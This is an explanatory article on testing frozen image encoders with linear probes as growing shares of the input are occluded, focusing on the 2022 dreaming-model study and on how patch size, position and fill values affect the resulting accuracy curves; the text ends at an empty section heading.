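# Testing learned representations with linear probes on increasingly occluded inputs

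## What the test measures and the ideas it rests on

Linear probing under occlusion tests how well a neural network's internal description of an image holds up when part of the image is hidden. A researcher fixes the weights of a trained network and, using only intact images, trains a simple classifier to name the object in an image from the numbers the network produces. The researcher then covers a growing share of each test image, without changing the network or the classifier, and plots the share of correct labels against the share of the image covered. *Learning cortical representations through perturbed and adversarial dreaming* (Deperrois, Petrovici and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a direct test of out-of-distribution generalisation, meaning performance on inputs unlike those in the training data. That is true for the classifier, which was trained only on intact images, but may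 not be true for the network, whose own training may have included covered images.

### Encoder, representation and probe

The network in this test is the encoder, a function that turns an input into a vector of numbers called the representation, written z. A small colour image of 32 × 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers, and its representation might hold 256. These 256 values result from training, and nobody assigns them meanings, but researchers can study how the vectors of many images are positioned relative to one another. Many current encoders also train without labels, on tasks built from the images themselves, so a further step is needed to connect z with the names of object classes.

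The linear probe makes that connection. It is a classifier that predicts the label from a weighted sum of the entries of z. For ten classes and 256 entries, its weights form a table W of ten rows and 256 columns, and each row yields the score of one class:

y = Wz

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = exp(y_k) / Σ_j exp(y_j)

If the correct class is t, the cross-entropy loss for that image is −log p_t. The loss is close to zero when p_t is close to one, and it grows without limit as p_t approaches zero. Training adjusts W to minimise the average loss over the labelled images, while the encoder stays fixed. The probe predicts the class with the highest score. Some versions add a constant to each score so that the boundaries between classes don't have to pass through the origin.

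Researchers split the labelled images into a training set, on which they fit W, and a test set, on which they measure accuracy, because a probe with thousands of weights can do well on its training images partly by memorising them. *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) describes the usual routine: freeze the encoder, train a linear classifier with cross-entropy, measure accuracy on separate, clean test images, and average over five runs with different random seeds. The occlusion test changes this routine only by occluding the test images.

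Occlusion here means replacing part of the input, usually with something uninformative. The fill value is the replacement, such as a constant grey. The occlusion level is the share of the input replaced or, in some studies, the probability of replacing any one patch. A clean probe is a linear probe trained only on representations of unoccluded inputs, while a matched probe is trained at the same occlusion level as its test inputs. The accuracy curve plots the clean probe's accuracy against the occlusion level.

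An example with two numbers per image shows what happens along that line. The two classes are car and ship, and training has given W the row (1, −1) for car and (−1, 1) for ship. The car score is then z₁ − z₂ and the ship score is z₂ − z₁, so the decision boundary is the diagonal z₁ = z₂. An intact photograph of a car has z = (3, 1), which gives scores of 2 and −2 and a 98% probability of car. Covering a quarter of the photograph moves z to (2, 1.2), and the probability of car drops to 83%. Covering half moves z to (1, 1.5), which gives scores of −0.5 and 0.5 and a 27% probability of car. The probe now classifies the photograph as a ship, even though W hasn't changed and the covering added nothing that looks like a ship.

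The two moves in this example are almost equally long, but only the second changes the accuracy, because only the second crosses the boundary. Direction matters as well as distance. A shift from (3, 1) to (6, 4) is far longer than either move but leaves both scores unchanged. An accuracy curve therefore shows how many test images still lie on the correct side of the boundary at each occlusion level, not how far their representations have moved.

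### Why the probe is linear and the encoder frozen

The method takes its name from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which fitted linear classifiers to every layer of image-recognition networks. The paper compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. A probe has its own trainable parameters, but it never affects the network it measures. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method in language research, traces the practice to two earlier studies, from 2015, that trained classifiers on word vectors.

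Alain and Bengio explained the choice of a linear classifier by comparing a picture of a lion with the raw bytes of the image file. The bytes hold at least as much information, but a person on the savannah could act in time only on the picture. Similarly, each layer of a neural network computes its output from the layer before, so by the data processing inequality it can't contain more information about the label than its predecessor. Yet probes do better on later layers, which arrange the information so that a flat boundary can separate the classes more easily. In ResNet-50, a network trained on the ImageNet photographs, Alain and Bengio found that a probe after the first block mislabelled 94% of validation images and a probe after the last block 31%. The later probe also had 2,048 input features, compared with 256 for the earlier one, which may account for part of the improvement.

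A powerful classifier could recognize the object itself from the early layers, or even the pixels, so a high score would reflect the classifier's ability rather than the quality of the representation. A linear probe can only compute weighted sums of the entries of z, so it has to rely on information that the representation already makes linearly accessible. Alain and Bengio gave a second, more practical reason for using linear probes. Fitting a linear classifier with softmax and cross-entropy is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Probes with several layers lose that property.

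The preference for linear probes has experimental support. Belinkov describes a control by Hewitt and Liang, who trained probes on random labels, which a probe can learn only by memorising them. Linear probes tended to do much worse on the random labels than on the real ones, as they should, while non-linear probes often did well on both. Pimentel and colleagues, however, argued that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a representation contains. The disagreement is largely about what to measure. An occlusion curve from a linear probe shows how much information remains easy to read out, and it can fall while harder-to-read information survives.

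Freezing the encoder also helps separate its contribution from the probe's. If its weights could change while the probe trained, the labels would alter z, and the result would describe a new network instead of the one under study. Both encoder and probe stay fixed during the test, so the points on the curve differ only in how the input is covered. Freezing also saves computation, because the researcher can compute the training representations once and store them. Alain and Bengio could process about 100 images a second through ResNet-50 but about 6,000 a second from saved features. According to *The JEPA Predictor* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026), probing a frozen encoder has become the default way to evaluate encoders trained without labels. *DINOv3* (2025), the report on a widely used vision encoder from Meta, extends the method beyond naming objects, using linear layers on frozen outputs to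 outline objects and estimate depth.

However, a probe can do well even when the network has learned nothing. On handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that the layers of an untrained network, with random weights, already cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue more generally in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth property of the input from any sufficiently rich set of features, even random ones. In their simulation, a probe recovered two hidden variables almost perfectly from a random network about 100 units wide, and did no better with a trained network. One remedy they propose is to train a probe in one condition and test it in another. In the simulation, trained networks did better than random ones on this test at small and moderate widths, but the random ones caught up at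 large widths.

The occlusion test has the same form, with intact images as the first condition and covered images as the second, so it is harder than ordinary probing. For their vision models, Kutluozen and colleagues changed the drawing style instead of covering the images. In their view, poor transfer counts against the idea that the representation encodes a property in a simple linear way, but good transfer does not prove it.

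A successful probe also does not show that the network itself uses the information. Belinkov calls this a main limitation of the method, because the network and the probe are trained separately and the network's own task plays no part in the probe's score. The evidence he reviews, all from language models, is mixed. Elazar and colleagues found that removing a grammatical property from a model's representations did not always do much harm to its predictions, even when probes could read that property very well. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a model's representations and saw its handling of subject–verb agreement improve, which suggests that the model did use what the probe had found. The caution applies even more to an encoder trained without labels, since it makes no decision about object classes. A high accuracy curve means that a separate classifier could still use the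 encoder's representations to tell cars from ships.

### Two distributions, two senses of out-of-distribution

A dataset is a sample from a distribution, which is the population of possible inputs together with how often each kind occurs. Distribution shift is a difference between the distributions of the training and test data. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) work with covariate shift in *LAION-C*, a benchmark of distorted images. In this kind of shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label does not. Moderate occlusion fits this definition well enough, because a car with a grey square over one wheel is still a car. Occlusion fits less well near full coverage, where all classes look alike.

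An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution than the training inputs. The occlusion test involves two sets of training inputs, the probe's and the encoder's, which are often quite different. Covered images are OOD for the clean probe because the researcher trains it without them, but they may or may not be OOD for the encoder, depending on what it was trained on.

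In practice, many encoders have trained on inputs similar to the occluded test images. *DINOv3* is one example. *Growing to See* (2026), which follows the model's public training recipe for ImageNet, masks blocks of patches in half of the large image crops. A masked patch in training differs from a grey square in a test photograph, so the overlap is partial, but missing regions are not new to such an encoder. The dreaming model of Deperrois and colleagues is a clearer case, because one phase of its training matches the representations of occluded, internally generated images to those of the originals.

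Encoders trained on web images raise a subtler difficulty because nobody knows exactly what their training data contain. Li and colleagues looked through LAION, a very large public collection of web images, and easily found examples of the blur, noise and other corruptions that an older benchmark, ImageNet-C, had used as unfamiliar inputs. A good score on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect exposure to these corruptions more than generalisation. Li and colleagues built a replacement with six distortions that are more artificial, two of which, overlaid geometric shapes and pasted stickers, occlude parts of the image. By a standard measure of distance between image collections, the new images are about 70 from LAION, compared with about 40 for the older ones.

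Training on web images does not necessarily make every kind of occlusion familiar to an encoder. Chandler and Mingolla (2016), in *Mitigation of Effects of Occlusion on Object Recognition with Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that people tend to photograph things that are in full view and near the centre of the frame, so heavily hidden objects are rare in collections built from shared photographs. How unusual a half-covered image is for a given encoder depends on its training recipe and data, and has to be checked for each encoder. When two encoders differ in this, the one with the higher curve may have had more relevant training. That training helps anyone who wants to use the encoder on occluded images, but it makes the higher curve weak evidence that the encoder generalises to unfamiliar inputs.

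### Occlusion curves before 2022

Plots of classification accuracy against occlusion predate the dreaming model, and the early ones differ in what data their classifiers were trained on. In *Competition improves robustness against loss of information*, Kermani Kolankeh, Teichmann and Hamker (2015) compared four methods of learning visual features from handwritten digits. They trained each method on intact digits, then fitted a linear classifier to its outputs for the same digits. At test time they set between 5% and 60% of each digit's own pixels to zero, in steps of five percentage points, and left the background unchanged. The classifier is effectively a clean probe. It uses linear discriminant analysis, which finds its weights by a different rule from cross-entropy but also produces linear decision boundaries. Since the feature-learning methods had not trained on occluded digits either,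 the test inputs were OOD for both the encoder and the probe, a cleaner setup than in many later studies.

The four methods performed similarly on intact digits, but their performance differed more as pixels were removed. Methods whose units suppress one another's activity performed best on occluded digits. Independent component analysis, which has no such competition when it computes its output, gave no improvement over classifying the raw data. The study also gives a real example of the point about distance and direction. With 40% of the digit pixels removed, the representations of a network with learned inhibition between its units had turned less from their original direction (a cosine of 0.76, where 1 means no turn) than those of a predictive-coding model (0.61), yet the predictive-coding model was more accurate at the larger occlusion levels.

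Chandler and Mingolla trained a whole convolutional network, features and classifier together, rather than a probe on a frozen encoder. They used photographs of toys in five classes and overlaid the test images with bars, blobs or random specks. One version of the network trained on 24,300 intact image pairs, a second on 243,000 pairs that mixed intact and occluded images, and a third on 243,000 pairs that were all occluded. The first version was the most accurate on intact test images, but its accuracy fell much faster with occlusion, towards the 20% expected from guessing. That curve resembles a clean probe's, and the occluded test images were OOD in both senses. But because the features and the classifier had trained together on the same images, we can't tell from the curve whether the features had become worse or the final classification step had stopped suiting them.

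## The protocol step by step in the 2022 dreaming-model study

Chandler and Mingolla trained features and classifier together, so their curve could not show which had failed. Deperrois and colleagues trained them separately, first an encoder that uses no labels and then a linear probe on top of it. They built a model of how dreaming might help the brain learn to recognise objects, and used the occlusion test to measure what one of the model's two kinds of dream contributes. That kind of dream also involves covered images, so interpreting the curve requires knowing how the model was trained.

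### The encoder and its three training phases

The model has two networks. The encoder E turns a 32 × 32-pixel image into a vector z of 256 numbers, and the generator G turns z back into an image. The encoder is a small four-layer convolutional network, which slides learned filters across the image. A side branch after the third layer outputs another number, d, which estimates whether the image is a real photograph or came from the generator.

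Training uses the photographs in batches of 64, and each batch goes through three phases named after brain states. In the wake phase, the encoder computes z for each photograph and the generator rebuilds the photograph from z. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared difference between the original and the copy. It also pushes the entries of z towards a mean of zero and a variance of one, and trains the side branch to classify the photographs as real. The model then stores the 64 z vectors as a simple stand-in for memories in the hippocampus.

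The NREM phase, named after non-rapid-eye-movement sleep, replays those memories. The generator turns each stored z back into an image, a mask covers some of its patches, and the encoder computes a new vector from what is left. Training changes the encoder so that the new vector comes closer to the stored one. The loss is

L_NREM = (1/b) Σ_i ‖z_i − E(G(z_i) ⊙ ω)‖²

where b is the batch size, ω is a mask of ones and zeros, and ⊙ stands for multiplication pixel by pixel. For every batch, the program draws a new covering probability, anywhere from 0 to 1, and a new patch width, from 1 to 8 pixels. The generator's weights stay fixed in this phase.

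In the REM phase (rapid-eye-movement sleep), the generator starts from a blend of one quarter stored z, one quarter z from the previous batch, and one half random noise. Training changes the encoder so that d marks the resulting image as generated, and changes the generator in the opposite direction, so that its images become harder to tell from photographs. Generative adversarial networks, a family of image generators, work on the same principle. The REM phase does not cover any patches of the image, and none of the three phases uses labels.

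### From the frozen encoder to the accuracy curve

Deperrois and colleagues ran the whole procedure on two datasets. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cars and dogs. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and its classes are the ten digits. The test has five steps:

1. Train the encoder and generator for 50 epochs, or passes through the training set, and freeze them.
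2. Encode the intact training images and fit a 10 × 256 weight matrix W to the resulting vectors. The fit uses cross-entropy and batches of 64, and runs for 20 epochs at a learning rate of 0.2.
3. Divide each test image into patches of 4 × 4 pixels and set each patch to 0 with a fixed probability.
4. Encode the covered test images, pick the class with the highest score for each, and record the share of correct answers.
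5. Repeat this for probabilities from 0 to 100%, and for four networks with different random starting weights, and average over the networks.

The fill value of 0 is mid-grey because the generator produces pixel values between −1 and 1. W has no constant terms, so the probe has 2,560 weights in all.

The occlusion level in this study is the probability that each patch is covered, not the measured share of the image covered. A 32 × 32 pixel image contains 64 patches of 4 × 4 pixels, and each is covered independently of the others. At level p, the number of covered patches averages 64p, with a standard deviation of √(64p(1 − p)). At 50%, the average is 32 patches and the standard deviation is 4, so about three in four test images have between 44% and 56% of their area covered. All images have the same share covered only at 0% and 100%. Larger patches increase the variation. An image has only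 16 patches of 8 × 8 pixels, which doubles the standard deviation at 50% from about 6 to about 12 percentage points of the area.

In the instructions published with their code, Deperrois and colleagues set the occlusion levels ten percentage points apart, which gives eleven points per curve. The instructions call for running the evaluation script once per level, with 20 epochs of probe training each time. The eleven points therefore seem to come from eleven separate probes, all trained on the same intact images, rather than from one. Using separate probes should make little difference, because fitting a probe is a convex problem. Anyone repeating the test can avoid any difference by training one probe and reusing it at every level.

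The standard errors over the four networks are so small that the data points hide the error bars. These errors reflect how much the result depends on the starting weights, but not the uncertainty from the choice of test images, which all four networks share. Deperrois and colleagues show curves only for 4 × 4 patches and mention that other sizes gave similar results.

### Accuracy with and without the NREM phase

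To find out what each phase contributes, Deperrois and colleagues trained reduced versions of the model and tested them in the same way. The table gives the clean probe's percentage accuracy on intact test images after 50 epochs, with the standard error over four networks.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| All three phases | 58.25 ± 0.70 | 78.92 ± 0.40 |
| No NREM phase | 58.00 ± 0.34 | 73.25 ± 0.22 |
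| REM phase with single memories and no noise | 53.87 ± 0.85 | 60.87 ± 5.07 |
| No REM phase | 46.00 ± 0.43 | 42.30 ± 1.51 |
| Wake phase only | 42.25 ± 0.54 | 41.93 ± 0.65 |

The full model reaches about 58% accuracy on CIFAR-10 (the article's main text gives "around 59%") and 79% on SVHN. In his later doctoral thesis, *Learning to Dream, Dreaming to Learn*, Deperrois trained the encoder with all the labels and reached roughly 75% and 93%. The probe's accuracy is therefore about 17 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 14 points lower on SVHN when the encoder is trained without labels.

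On intact images, the REM phase matters most. Without it, accuracy drops by 12 points on CIFAR-10 and by almost 37 on SVHN. However, the models without REM also differ in other ways, because they needed adjustments. Deperrois and colleagues added noise to z before it entered the generator, since accuracy otherwise began to decline after about 25 epochs. In the version that kept the NREM phase, they also halved the weight of the NREM loss because it had been lowering accuracy on intact images.

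The occlusion test compares the full model with the one that skips the NREM phase. The full model's accuracy falls as the occlusion level rises and reaches chance level when the image is entirely grey (for SVHN, always guessing the most common digit gives 18.9%). Without the NREM phase, accuracy is lower at the same occlusion level and falls much faster. On CIFAR-10, the two models differ by a quarter of a percentage point on intact images, less than either standard error. Their accuracies separate once patches are occluded, so the gap is an effect of occlusion.

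The SVHN result is harder to interpret because removing the NREM phase lowers accuracy even on intact images, by 5.7 points, which is more than ten times the standard error of the difference. Only the part of the gap between the SVHN curves beyond those 5.7 points therefore counts as extra robustness to occlusion. Deperrois and colleagues tabulate accuracies only for intact images and plot the rest, so they don't give a number for "much faster".

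The comparison also does not show which part of the NREM phase is responsible, because skipping the phase removes the covered patches, the replay of memories, and one of the three weight updates that the encoder receives per batch. A version that replayed memories without covering them would separate the effect of the patches from the other two, but the published experiments do not include one.

In one variation, Deperrois and colleagues fed the NREM phase blends of memories and noise, as in the REM phase, instead of single memories. The resulting encoder was less accurate on occluded images than the original. They see a parallel to the brain, which according to one hypothesis replays single episodes during NREM sleep. The thesis suggests a more technical explanation. Deperrois argues there that the NREM phase helps only because the wake phase has taught the generator to rebuild the photograph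 behind a stored z. If the dream did not correspond to that photograph, matching the vectors would not make z more robust and would even impair learning. A blend corresponds to no photograph, so by the same argument it should help less.

The occlusion curves come from epoch 50. When Deperrois and colleagues continued training to 100 epochs, accuracy on intact images tended to decline in the models without an NREM phase. They suggest that the phase prevents overfitting, which means fitting quirks of the training images that don't carry over to new ones. A comparison at a later epoch might therefore show a wider gap between models with and without the phase at every occlusion level, including 0%.

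### How far occlusion moves the representation

Accuracy changes only when a representation crosses a decision boundary. Deperrois and colleagues also measured the movement itself, at an occlusion level of 30%. They took 10,000 pairs, each consisting of an image and its occluded version, and averaged the straight-line distance between the two representations. They then divided this by the average distance between the representations of 10,000 pairs of images from different classes:

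R = mean ‖E(x) − E(x ⊙ ω)‖ / mean ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖

Here x and x′ belong to different classes. The division makes encoders comparable, since halving every entry of z would halve both averages and leave R the same. An R close to 0 means that covering 30% of an image hardly moves its representation, while an R close to 1 means that the covering moves it about as far as swapping the image for one of another class.

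A companion ratio, computed only on intact images, divides the average distance between images of the same class by the average distance between images of different classes. A lower value means more compact classes.

Removing the NREM phase and removing the REM phase harm the representations in different ways. Without NREM, R rises significantly, and occluded images lie far from their originals. Without REM, occluded images still lie near their originals, but the classes are no longer compact, and the companion ratio rises to about the level of an untrained network. An encoder can therefore be stable under occlusion and still separate the classes too poorly for a linear probe to do well. If a probe does badly at 30% occlusion, the two ratios help to show whether occlusion moved the images or the classes already overlapped without it.

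Both ratios come directly from z, without the probe. The first manuscript, however, plotted the same representations after passing z through the probe's weights and then reducing it to two dimensions. Blake Richards of McGill University, one of the reviewers, objected that those weights are trained to separate the classes, so the plot repeated what the accuracy had already shown. Deperrois and colleagues replaced it with a principal component analysis of z, which shows the directions along which the representations vary most. The new plot, for the digits 0 to 3, shows the same pattern as the ratios.

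R is not independent of the training, because its numerator is almost the same quantity as the NREM loss, the squared distance between a stored z and the representation of its occluded dream. The numerator uses dataset images instead of dreams. A lower R in the full model is good evidence that the training achieved its aim and that the effect carries over from generated images to real ones, but any successful version of the NREM phase should produce it. The companion ratio is more informative because no term in the training loss directly rewards compact classes. It also gets worse without the NREM phase, which suggests that the phase does more than bring the representations of occluded images closer to those of their originals.

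Neither ratio takes direction into account, so two encoders with the same R can still have quite different accuracies at 30% occlusion.

### The published peer review

*eLife* rejected the first manuscript but invited a revised version, and later published the reviewers' comments with the replies. The reviewers liked the model. Their main complaints were that the manuscript used "semantization" differently from memory researchers and did not explain why the model worked. The occlusion test was a side issue for them, but two of their comments address central parts of it.

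The first reviewer thought the occluded images were altered training images, and asked whether the result also held for images the model had not trained on. This matters because an encoder might recognise a fragment of a photograph it had already processed dozens of times, which would be little evidence that it could recognise fragments of new photographs. Deperrois and colleagues answered that they had used test images from the beginning, and made this clear in the revised text.

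Richards raised the more serious objection. He found it odd that removing the NREM phase hardly affected accuracy on intact images. He wrote that the phase only helped the system recognise occluded images, which was "a wee bit trivial/obvious" because the phase trains on occluded images. He guessed that more varied alterations would also improve accuracy on intact images, and pointed to SimCLR, which trains an encoder to produce similar representations for differently altered versions of the same photograph.

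In their reply, Deperrois and colleagues largely accepted the point. They described the NREM phase as a form of data augmentation, the common practice of adding altered copies of the training images, and agreed that it mainly helps with occlusion. They noted that methods like SimCLR also push the representations of different photographs apart, which their model does not do.

The thesis supports this reading. In a follow-up experiment, Deperrois gave the encoder labels for some or all of the training images during the wake phase. In models without a REM phase, adding the NREM phase then brought little or no gain on intact images. He wrote that this was probably because the NREM phase improves performance only on perturbed data. In models with a REM phase, adding the NREM phase brought a gain of 5.7 points on intact images, according to the published SVHN figures. Richards's objection does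 not apply to that gain, because the NREM phase does not train on intact images.

The method can be useful as a model of sleep even if it counts as data augmentation. Ordinary augmentation alters the original photographs, so it needs to keep them. Here the generator produces images from stored vectors of 256 numbers, which is closer to what a sleeping brain could do. Deperrois and colleagues predict from this model that animals with impaired NREM sleep should respond unreliably to partly hidden objects even when they respond accurately to fully visible ones. The prediction rests on the difference between the two curves and doesn't depend on whether the encoder was trained on occluded images.

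### How directly the curve tests out-of-distribution generalisation

Deperrois and colleagues make the stronger claim that adding occlusions "directly tests the out-of-distribution generalization capabilities of the learned representations", reasoning that the probe was trained on intact images and the test images were new. Both statements are correct, but they make the occluded images out-of-distribution only for the probe.

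The full model's encoder had already trained on images covered in this way. The test uses patches 4 pixels wide and probabilities from 0 to 100%, all within the range the NREM phase draws from. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which makes about 780 batches per epoch and 39,000 over 50 epochs. If the eight patch widths were equally likely, nearly 5,000 of those batches, or more than 300,000 covered images, had the same 4 × 4 patches as the test.

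The test still differs from the NREM phase, because it occludes photographs that were not used in training rather than generated images. The full model's curve shows that the stability learned on dreams extends to these new photographs. This generalisation is modest, since the wake phase trains the generator to make images that resemble photographs. By a standard measure of realism, the dreams do move closer to the photographs as training proceeds.

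The description fits the model without the NREM phase much better. Its encoder trained on photographs and on unoccluded generated images, so the grey patches are new to both the encoder and the probe. This model's accuracy also falls faster. The gap between the two curves therefore measures how much an encoder gains from training on occluded images.

The full model's curve still matters in practice, because if an encoder in the brain placed occluded images near their originals, the areas that read out its representation would not have to learn each object again for when it is partly hidden.

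Testing the claim about generalisation would require a disturbance that the NREM phase doesn't include. Deperrois and colleagues list noise, varying viewing angles and occlusion as natural changes that should leave a representation intact, but they test only occlusion. Adding noise to the test images, or rotating them, would show whether the benefit of the NREM phase extends beyond covered patches. A smaller change would be to limit the NREM phase to patches up to 4 pixels wide and test with patches 8 pixels wide. If the full model kept its lead in such tests, the case for better generalisation would be much stronger, but if the lead disappeared, Richards's description of the result would be about right.

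## How the way of covering the input changes the result

Covering the same share of an image in different ways can give very different results. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) measured how often ResNet-50 still named the object in ImageNet photographs after random patches of 16 × 16 pixels were removed. Averaged over the same occlusion levels, its accuracy was 18% with black patches, 24% with grey ones, and 58% with a technique that keeps the covered areas out of the network's calculations.

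Most research on covering methods uses complete image classifiers rather than clean probes. A classifier trained on intact images has the same difficulty as a clean probe when parts of the image are missing, so the effects described below should occur in both, though perhaps to different degrees.

### Patch size and the number of covered patches

When a program covers each patch independently, as in the dreaming-model study, the covered share varies between images, and more so with larger patches. For n patches and a covering probability p, the standard deviation of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). For an image of 32 × 32 pixels and p = 0.5:

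| Patch size (pixels) | Patches per image | Covered on average | Standard deviation (patches) | Standard deviation (share of area) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 64 | 32 | 4 | 6.25% |
| 8 × 8 | 16 | 8 | 2 | 12.5% |
| 16 × 16 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 25% |

With 8 × 8 patches, about one image in 13 is at most a quarter covered or at least three quarters covered. With 16 × 16 patches, one in eight is either intact or completely covered.

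Each point on the accuracy curve averages over images with different shares covered, which blurs the curve. Suppose a probe is 90% accurate when no more than half of the image is covered, and 10% accurate beyond that. At p = 0.4, the measured accuracy should be 90%, but with 8 × 8 patches about 14% of the images have more than half their area covered, which lowers the result to 79%. With 4 × 4 patches it is 87%. The probe therefore seems less robust to large patches, even though patch size has no effect on it in this example.

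Covering an exact number of randomly chosen patches in each image gives all images at one level the same covered share. Any remaining difference between patch sizes is then a real effect. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, covered exactly k of 16 patches, with k from 0 to 15.

The size and alignment of the covered patches can change the result, particularly in vision transformers. These networks cut an image into patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and turn each into a vector called a token. Layers of self-attention then combine information from tokens anywhere in the image. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues found in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) that transformers perform much better when the covered patches match the network's own patches or are multiples of them. This may be because matching patches leave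 more tokens intact. Covering half of an image in matching 16 × 16 patches leaves half of the tokens untouched, whereas covering half of it in independently chosen 4 × 4 patches leaves any given token untouched with a probability of only 1 in 65,536.

When Naseer and colleagues shifted their masks out of line with the network's grid, transformers still mostly outperformed ResNet-50, although one large model, ViT-L, lost much of its accuracy. Masking with very large patches of 56 × 56 pixels narrowed the gap between the two kinds of network, probably because a few such patches can hide everything distinctive about an object.

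### The position of the patches

Balasubramanian and Feizi found that covering random parts of an image with black or grey squares did more harm than covering the most informative parts first, which would be expected to do more. The table gives ResNet-50's average accuracy over all occlusion levels for 16 × 16 patches. Layer masking keeps covered areas out of the calculations by applying the mask at every layer. It also fills a thin border with averages of neighbouring values to avoid a sharp edge.

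| Covering | Random order | Most informative first | Least informative first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 18% | 34% | 58% |
| Grey | 24% | 37% | 62% |
| Layer masking | 58% | 48% | 70% |

Layer masking restores the expected order. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that scattered squares look like a maze or a crossword puzzle, both of which are ImageNet classes, while the informative parts of a photograph tend to form one connected area. When they covered irregular segments that follow the contours in the image, the expected order returned even with grey, with 46% for random segments and 14% for the most informative first. For this network, a curve based on random squares reflects the pattern of the squares as much as the missing content.

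Position also determines how much of the object is hidden. Naseer and colleagues note that a tenth of the pixels may hold half of the information about the foreground. Covering scattered patches at random averages over such cases, but a single randomly placed block may hit the object or miss it, so individual images at the same level of occlusion can differ greatly in difficulty.

### Missing evidence and added edges

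A grey or black patch removes evidence about the object, but it also adds edges and a block of uniform colour, so the accuracy curve combines the two effects. *On the Effects of Artificial Data Modification* (Marcu and Prügel-Bennett, 2021) illustrates this with two imaginary classifiers that separate cats from trucks. One recognises cats only by their pointed ears, while the other uses the whole animal. If a large rectangle covers the ears, the first classifier fails because it has lost its only evidence. The second may also fail, because long horizontal and vertical edges are typical of trucks. If so, the two get the same score, although enough of the cat is still visible for the second to recognise it.

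Marcu and Prügel-Bennett compared each class's share of the wrong predictions on intact and covered images. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, the extra errors caused by rectangles favoured trucks. When they removed trucks from the dataset and trained new networks, the errors shifted to ships. Replacing the black fill with pieces of other images also changed the measured robustness by more than the margin of error.

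As an alternative to plain accuracy, they propose a ratio:

(training accuracy − test accuracy, covered) / (training accuracy − test accuracy, intact)

A robust network should stay accurate on covered training images, which keeps the ratio high. The ratio gave consistent results for black and patterned patches, but it suits a clean probe less well. A linear probe with few weights and many training images may be almost equally accurate on the training and test sets, and dividing by the near-zero gap between those accuracies makes the ratio unstable. A high ratio could also mean that the encoder recognises fragments of photographs it trained on.

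Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, gave the distortion its usual name, missingness bias. When they blacked out random patches, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of its new predictions had little to do with the original ones. The predictions also changed quickly when the least relevant patches were blacked out first, which suggests that the black patches caused the change, rather than the lost evidence.

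Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often a classifier predicts each class with and without covering:

D = Σ_k q_k log(q_k / p_k)

Here p_k is the share of intact images that the probe assigns to class k, and q_k is the same share for covered images. If the shares don't change, D is zero. If the probe divides intact images equally among ten classes but labels half of the covered ones as trucks and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine classes, D is 0.51. The check takes almost no extra computation because the occlusion test already produces the predictions. It can miss a distortion if the added errors cancel out across classes.

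Other fill values don't solve the problem. Jain and colleagues tried the dataset's mean colour, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel, and the results closely resembled those for black. Blurring the patches reduced the bias but left some information visible. Even when the whole photograph was blurred, Jain and colleagues could still roughly make out the object. Filling the patches with a generative model has the same drawback, because the model may redraw a dog's hidden snout, as Balasubramanian and Feizi note.

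The encoder's training also affects the result. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that a ResNet-50 whose training images had included grey patches lost far less accuracy when they covered images with grey. Grey patches are common in such training, so testing with them favours encoders trained on them. Even after this training, the network could still identify a hidden object from the outline of its cover when the two had the same shape, as with a grey area in the shape of sunglasses.

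In the most recent of these studies, Sridhar and colleagues corrected the bias without changing the network. They fitted a linear transformation of a frozen classifier's class scores so that a covered input would receive the label the classifier had given the intact one. For ten classes, the transformation has only 110 adjustable numbers. It consistently reduced the bias across medical images, texts and tables, and often did as well as retraining the whole model. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that the bias is often "superficial", meaning that it lies in the outputs rather than deep in the representation. Accuracy was similar or somewhat better after the correction, so restoring the balance between classes does not by itself bring back the correct labels.

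### Dropping patches from a vision transformer

With a vision transformer, researchers can remove part of an image instead of painting over it. Self-attention accepts any number of tokens, so they can turn the whole image into tokens, delete those from the covered area and pass on the rest with their original positions. This avoids fill values and artificial edges. If the covered area doesn't align with the network's patches, Jain and colleagues delete every token it touches, which removes slightly more of the image than intended.

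In one set of experiments, ViT-S, a small transformer, kept its predictions spread almost evenly over the classes when tokens were dropped. A second version trained with half of the tokens missing behaved much like the original, but ResNet-50 behaved very differently after retraining with black patches. Missing tokens therefore seem to disturb a transformer much less than black patches disturb a convolutional network. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives similar examples, in which transformers classify masked images correctly after losing the masked tokens while ResNet-50 gets them wrong.

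Despite its name, Naseer and colleagues' PatchDrop method keeps all the tokens and sets the pixels of the chosen patches to zero. *TransMix* (2021), which repeats the test, also describes "patch dropping" as inserting blank patches. With half of the patches blank, Naseer and colleagues measured an accuracy of 70% for DeiT-S, a transformer, and 0.1% for ResNet-50, which has about as many parameters. They also measured the correlation between the networks' final features, which correspond to the representation z, for intact and half-covered images. It was 0.77 for DeiT-B, a larger transformer, and 0.13 for ResNet-50.

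Part of this gap may come from training, since the DeiT models train on heavily altered images. But Jain and colleagues trained ViT-S and ResNet-50 with the same basic image alterations, and ViT-S still did much better, even with black patches. Dropping the tokens improved its results further. This suggests that the architecture itself helps and that dropping tokens adds to that benefit.

Dropping the covered tokens tests what an encoder can do with the visible part alone, but the experimenter has to specify which part is covered. Painting over that part tests whether the encoder can handle a cover without information about where it is, as it would have to with an ordinary photograph. Because these are different tests, the two curves should share a plot only if they are clearly labeled.

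### Real objects as occluders

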